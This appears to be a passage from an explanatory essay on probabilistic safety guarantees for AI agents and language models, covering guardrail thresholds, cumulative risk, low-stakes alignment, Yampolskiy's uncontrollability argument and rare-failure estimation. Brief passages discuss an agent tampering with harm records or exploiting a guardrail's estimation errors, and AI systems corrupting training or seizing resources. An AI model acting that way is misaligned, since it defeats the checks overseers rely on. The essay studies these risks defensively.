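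"At every step" here means that all the *estimates* are valid together. Each one still limits only the chance of harm from one decision. A guardrail with C = 0.1 may allow an action with a 10% chance of harm on every turn, which Bengio and colleagues note would give a 93% chance of harm within 25 turns. With any fixed C above zero, an agent that always takes the largest permitted risk is certain to cause harm eventually.

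The designer can obtain infinite-horizon safety by lowering the threshold over time. If the thresholds C₁, C₂, C₃, … have a finite sum, Boole's inequality gives

P( harm ever occurs ) ≤ δ + C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + …

With δ = 1% and thresholds proportional to 1/t² that add up to another 1%, the agent is safe forever with probability at least 98%. By step 1,000, however, the guardrail must reject any action whose chance of harm exceeds about six in a billion under at least one plausible theory. The agent can continue only if it always has an action that is almost free of risk under every plausible theory.

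### Machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on an agent that chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns. Each machine had ten visible features, each present or absent, and a hidden rule determined which features raised the payout. At the start, all 1,024 possible rules were equally likely. If a payout exceeded a certain limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the most profitable machines were also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

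One guardrail calculated the exact chance of an explosion from the true rule. With a small C it prevented nearly all deaths, but at C = 0.1 the agent still died often. Since the guardrail's estimates were exact, these deaths came from allowing a risk on every turn.

The results for the cautious guardrail depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, it used very few theories, rarely rejected an action and let the agent die frequently. It rejected almost everything when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but also earned little reward. For 99% confidence, the proposition requires α to be below about one in 100,000 here, since each rule has a prior weight of 1/1,024. At intermediate values of α, this guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the predictions of all the theories.

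For larger values of α, the estimates were at or above the true risk much more often than the proposition guarantees. But when an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk, so most of the estimates that were high enough must have been for safer actions. A designer who chooses α by checking how often the bound holds on average could overlook failures on dangerous actions, where they matter most.

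### Tampering and learned estimates

An agent might also get around a guardrail by interfering with the records of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of actual harm with a theory of recorded harm. The two make the same predictions until the records first go wrong, so earlier evidence can't distinguish them, just as it can't distinguish μ from μ_E. With high probability, a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories. If tampering counts as harm under the theory of actual harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt.

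For realistic problems, a neural network would have to estimate the weights and find the most cautious plausible theory. Its errors could invalidate the bound, and the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with limiting how many harmless actions the guardrail rejects.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that would act as this kind of guardrail for other AI systems. Scientist AI would also reject questions whose premise is almost certainly false, because a probability conditional on an impossible premise is undefined.

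*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies a guardrail to the predictor's own answers. The guardrail compares the chance of harm if the predictor answers with the chance if it abstains, and withholds the answer if answering would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by a set limit or more. The designer sets this limit conservatively to allow for errors in the estimates. A limit of 0.01 allows each answer to raise the odds by about 1%. If 1,000 answers in a row each did so, the odds of harm would be about 22,000 times as high.

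## When is a weaker guarantee enough?

A limit on average harm is enough when each error does little damage and people can correct it. A finite-window guarantee is enough when the agent's work has an end. Neither is enough for an agent that runs indefinitely and could do irreversible harm. But if a disaster can also happen without the agent, no policy is safe forever, and we can ask only that the agent lower the existing risk or add little to it.

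### When single errors matter little

In the forum post *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Let ρ be the largest loss that any single decision can cause if the system behaves well from then on, and let k be the number of decisions it makes before retraining can take an error into account. The goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a well-aligned system, to at most order ρk√T.

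Suppose a sorting robot can do at most $1 of damage per decision and makes 1,000 decisions before retraining takes effect. Leaving out constant factors, the bound on total damage is about $32 million for a billion decisions, or 3 cents per decision. For a trillion decisions, it is about $1 billion, or 0.1 cents per decision. Under this bound, the total can grow forever and the robot may never stop making errors, but the average damage per decision shrinks towards zero. The bound is useless if one decision can cost more than everything the system will ever produce.

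Christiano argues that the total loss is the sum of the losses from single decisions. If designers could measure those losses, they could keep training the system on the decisions it actually faces. The system would handle new situations badly for a while, then adapt, and would lose little overall. The √T bound has been proved only for convex loss functions. Neural networks have non-convex ones, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

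The definition also requires that AI systems cannot corrupt their training or seize resources before retraining corrects them. Even then, retraining corrects only the errors that somebody recognises, and Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

Stakes depend on the agent's surroundings as well as the agent. An agent that deletes a company's database does little harm if the company has a backup from an hour ago, but may ruin the company if it has none. Backups, spending limits and mandatory delays can therefore turn some high-stakes decisions into low-stakes ones.

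### When the work ends

A robot with a one-in-a-trillion risk of a fatal accident at each decision is certain to have one in an endless run. If it makes ten decisions a second and its owner scraps it after five years, its total risk is only about 0.16%. However, the owner of a fleet has to count every robot, because a thousand of them have about a 79% chance of at least one fatal accident.

Requiring safety at every step of an endless run can also rule out useful work, as it did for the robot with the missing building plans and the shielded robot on the icy slope.

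### When one error is final

Averages are a poor guide when a single loss can be ruinous. Suppose one machine does one cent of damage at every step, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of doing $10,000 of damage at each step. Both do an average of one cent of damage per step. If each step earns two cents, an owner with $5,000 in reserve can run the first machine forever. With the second, the owner has at least a 22% chance of going bankrupt, because the reserve takes 250,000 steps to reach $10,000 and the damage may happen before then.

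Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that a superintelligent system would need the strong guarantee and that nobody can provide it. In an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares permanent control of such a system to a perpetual motion machine. His argument has four steps:

1. The system keeps learning, modifies itself and encounters malicious people.
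2. A person can replace a stolen credit card, but humanity can't recover from extinction.
3. The software must therefore have no bugs at the first attempt, and still have none after a hundred years or more.
4. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and self-modification can invalidate earlier proofs.

In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, Yampolskiy (2018) draws a similar contrast between cybersecurity, which aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, and AI safety, which must let none succeed. He calls that unachievable. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats his advice to "just wait longer" if a security system has not failed yet. A record without failures can't refute the implied claim that every such system will eventually fail, because a failure may always come later.

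In the interview, Yampolskiy imagines a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions. For a 99% chance of no catastrophe, the average risk per decision could be at most about 3 in 10²¹.

### Does the risk have to accumulate?

The chance of never failing is above zero if the per-step risks fall fast enough to have a finite sum. Yampolskiy says that verification might reach 99.9%, and the strength of his argument depends on what the remaining 0.1% measures. If it is the failure rate per decision, his imagined system will probably fail within a microsecond. If it is the chance that a proof of endless safety contains an error, it applies only once for the whole run, so the system has at least a 99.9% chance of never failing.

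Self-modification makes the risk accumulate again, because each new version needs a new proof. If every proof has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are correct tends to zero as the number of proofs grows. If the error probability instead starts at 0.1% and halves with each new proof, the total risk is at most 0.2%. Nobody has shown that verification can improve like this while systems become more complicated, and Yampolskiy expects safety to fall further behind capabilities. Hardware faults, which *On Controllability of AI* also mentions, add a risk that may not shrink.

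The forum post *Designing for perpetual control* asks whether a machine that keeps modifying itself must eventually take an unsafe path if only a tiny fraction of the possible paths are safe. The fraction alone doesn't determine the answer. If the delivery robot chooses between its two routes a hundred times, only one of about 10³⁰ possible sequences avoids the landing every time, but a robot that always takes the long way is certain to follow that sequence.

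*On Controllability of AI* also states that a single bug would negate any safety guarantee. But many bugs are harmless, and Fridman objects in the interview that unintended behaviour is far from destroying humanity. Yampolskiy answers that the possible damage grows with the system's capabilities.

### Ending the run or renewing permission

People can also set an end date, or let a system run only as long as a regulator keeps renewing its licence. Even frequent reviews lower the risk only if they lead to improvements or the regulator sometimes refuses to renew. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% risk of disaster and a 10% chance that the regulator withdraws the system for good. The risk of disaster over the system's whole life is then only about 1%. A discounted limit on harm in effect assumes that the system will stop at random, as it actually does here.

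This reply to Yampolskiy works only if people can stop the system and stopping it is safe. Stopping an aircraft in flight, for example, would not be safe. Yampolskiy thinks people could keep up with the dangers of a superintelligent system for a while but not indefinitely. If a new system with the same risk replaces each one the regulator withdraws, the total risk still keeps growing.

Experts disagree about whether we would get a second chance. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises behind opinions on AI risk from podcast interviews. They compared Yampolskiy's argument with that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks gradual development and countermeasures can manage the catastrophic risks. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They differ on how fast capabilities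 will arrive and whether failures will be recoverable, which in Christiano's terms is a disagreement about whether the stakes will stay low.

### When waiting is dangerous too

Suppose an earthquake could destroy the office building even while the delivery robot waits at its depot. Then no state is free of risk, so no policy has any chance of staying safe forever. A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* makes a similar point about humanity, whose risk of destroying itself accumulates whether or not it builds such AI.

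A guarantee can instead be relative to this baseline risk. For example, a designer could require the chance of survival with the agent to be at least 1 − δ times the chance without it, over any length of time. The difference between the two chances is no use for an endless run, because both chances tend to zero and so does their difference.

With a baseline risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 36.8%. An agent that adds a total risk of 1% lowers this chance to 36.4%. An agent that adds 1% at the start but then halves the baseline risk raises the chance to 60%, and its benefits outweigh its initial risk after about 20 years. Both agents meet the relative requirement with δ = 0.01. Whether an agent meets it depends on the estimate of the baseline risk, and a developer who exaggerates that estimate can justify almost any added risk.

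Kosoy studied this situation with a variant of delegative reinforcement learning. The environment has dangerous states, where a catastrophe may happen at any step, and safe states, where the agent can stay without risk. The advisor must act well in the safe states, but its actions in the dangerous states may carry a small risk.

In Kosoy's example, somebody must enter a secret code of n binary digits to prevent a disaster. The disaster strikes with a probability of about 1/n⁵ at each step, and submitting a wrong code triggers it at once. The advisor can recognise the right code but can only search for it at random. With 30 digits, the search takes on the order of a billion steps, but the disaster strikes after about 24 million steps on average. Somebody who knew the code would need about 30 steps, with a roughly one in a million risk of disaster. Kosoy's agent has a finite list of possible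 codes, so it can enter a candidate and let the advisor decide whether to submit it.

As the number of digits n grows, the agent's chance of a catastrophe tends to zero, even though the advisor's chance when acting alone tends to one. The bound on the agent's chance shrinks slowly, at the rate n^(−1/4). Ignoring constant factors, it is still 43% at n = 30. Once the agent reaches a safe state, though, its risk stops accumulating.

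### Limits on harm in language models

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one scoring model for helpfulness and another, the cost model, for harm. The cost model is meant to give harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. They started with the strict requirement that no response to any prompt may have a positive cost. Since this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they replaced it with a limit on the average cost. They note that a model that refuses to answer can also count as safe, but it isn't helpful.

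Negative costs make the average an especially weak constraint. If 99% of responses cost −1 and 1% cost 50, the average is −0.49, so the harmless responses more than offset the harmful ones. The earlier bound on the chance of any unsafe step doesn't apply here, because it assumes that costs are never negative. In practice, human evaluators rated a small model more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training.

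Later methods tighten the limit in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, then tests the finished model to give high confidence that its *average* cost is acceptable. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same kind of limit but, instead of retraining the model, balances reward and cost as it generates text.

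Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that an average can hide rare catastrophes. They want the new model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed *any* given level of cost. The constraint they train on is looser, because it adds up the improvements over the reference and ignores the deteriorations. Suppose every response of the reference model costs 1. A model whose responses cost 0 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the rest then scores an improvement of 0.99, although its average cost is 10. They acknowledge that this measure does not by itself guarantee the stricter condition they want. Giving more weight to the highest costs makes it harder for a model to score well despite rare, very high costs. In their experiments, the method's responses were less harmful than those of Safe RLHF and about as helpful.

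All these limits apply to a cost model's scores, which can differ from actual harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that a cost model trained on comparisons can rate a safe response as unsafe just because it is slightly worse than another safe one. Dai and colleagues also trained their cost model on absolute labels, which should reduce this problem. The cost model proposed in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time, which is not nearly often enough to verify a failure rate of one in a million.

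Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, return to a stricter constraint. Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the model unchanged and tracks how much of a harm budget remains as it generates a response. In the theory, using up the budget carries an infinite penalty, so a policy with a finite expected penalty must stay within the budget with probability one. The guarantee covers a single response of limited length, but because it holds with probability one, it does not weaken over repeated responses.

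The practical version replaces the infinite cost with a large finite one and searches a limited number of sampled continuations. It kept 91.04% of responses within the budget for a model without safety training and 100% for a model with it. The test set has 3,400 prompts, and even if none of that many responses failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.09% at 95% confidence. Ji and colleagues leave *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to defeat safety training, to future work. One competing method gave safe answers, but most were very short and unhelpful.

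### A thousand failures in a billion responses

If a model gives a harmful response once in a million times, a billion responses will contain about a thousand harmful ones. The first million alone have a 63% chance of containing at least one. For a 99% chance of none in a billion, the rate would have to be about one in 100 billion. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 billion test responses without a failure. A thousand failures are more tolerable when a company can correct them, as with wrong recipes, than when it can't, as with instructions for making a poison.

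Small tests can miss such failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions. When each model gave only its most likely response, four of the five responded harmfully to fewer than 2% of the questions. When each model gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses per question, between 18% and 99.5% of the questions got at least one harmful response, depending on the model. An automated judge classified the responses, so some of the increase may be false alarms. Even if every response were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the questions at least once.

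Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast risk at larger scales by estimating the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, then extrapolating from the ten highest values to the worst queries in a much larger set. If each query gets one response, the chance of at least one failure follows from the earlier product formula, with these probabilities in place of the per-step risks. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method assumes that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers, and its forecasts can vary with the test set.

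OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations using a new model before its release. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of undesired behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and at worst by a factor of about 10. The method can't measure rates below about one in 200,000, and a failure at that rate would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion responses. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests for rarer failures.

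Other methods make rare failures easier to sample. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift sampling towards unfinished responses that seem likely to end in failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter the model so that it fails more often, then correct for this by weighting each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. They argue that safe deployment depends on how often catastrophic events might occur, not on whether they can. Their method estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion on two small models. For the smaller model and events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true value. At that accuracy, a developer could not reliably distinguish a one-in-a-billion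 failure from a one-in-a-hundred-million failure.
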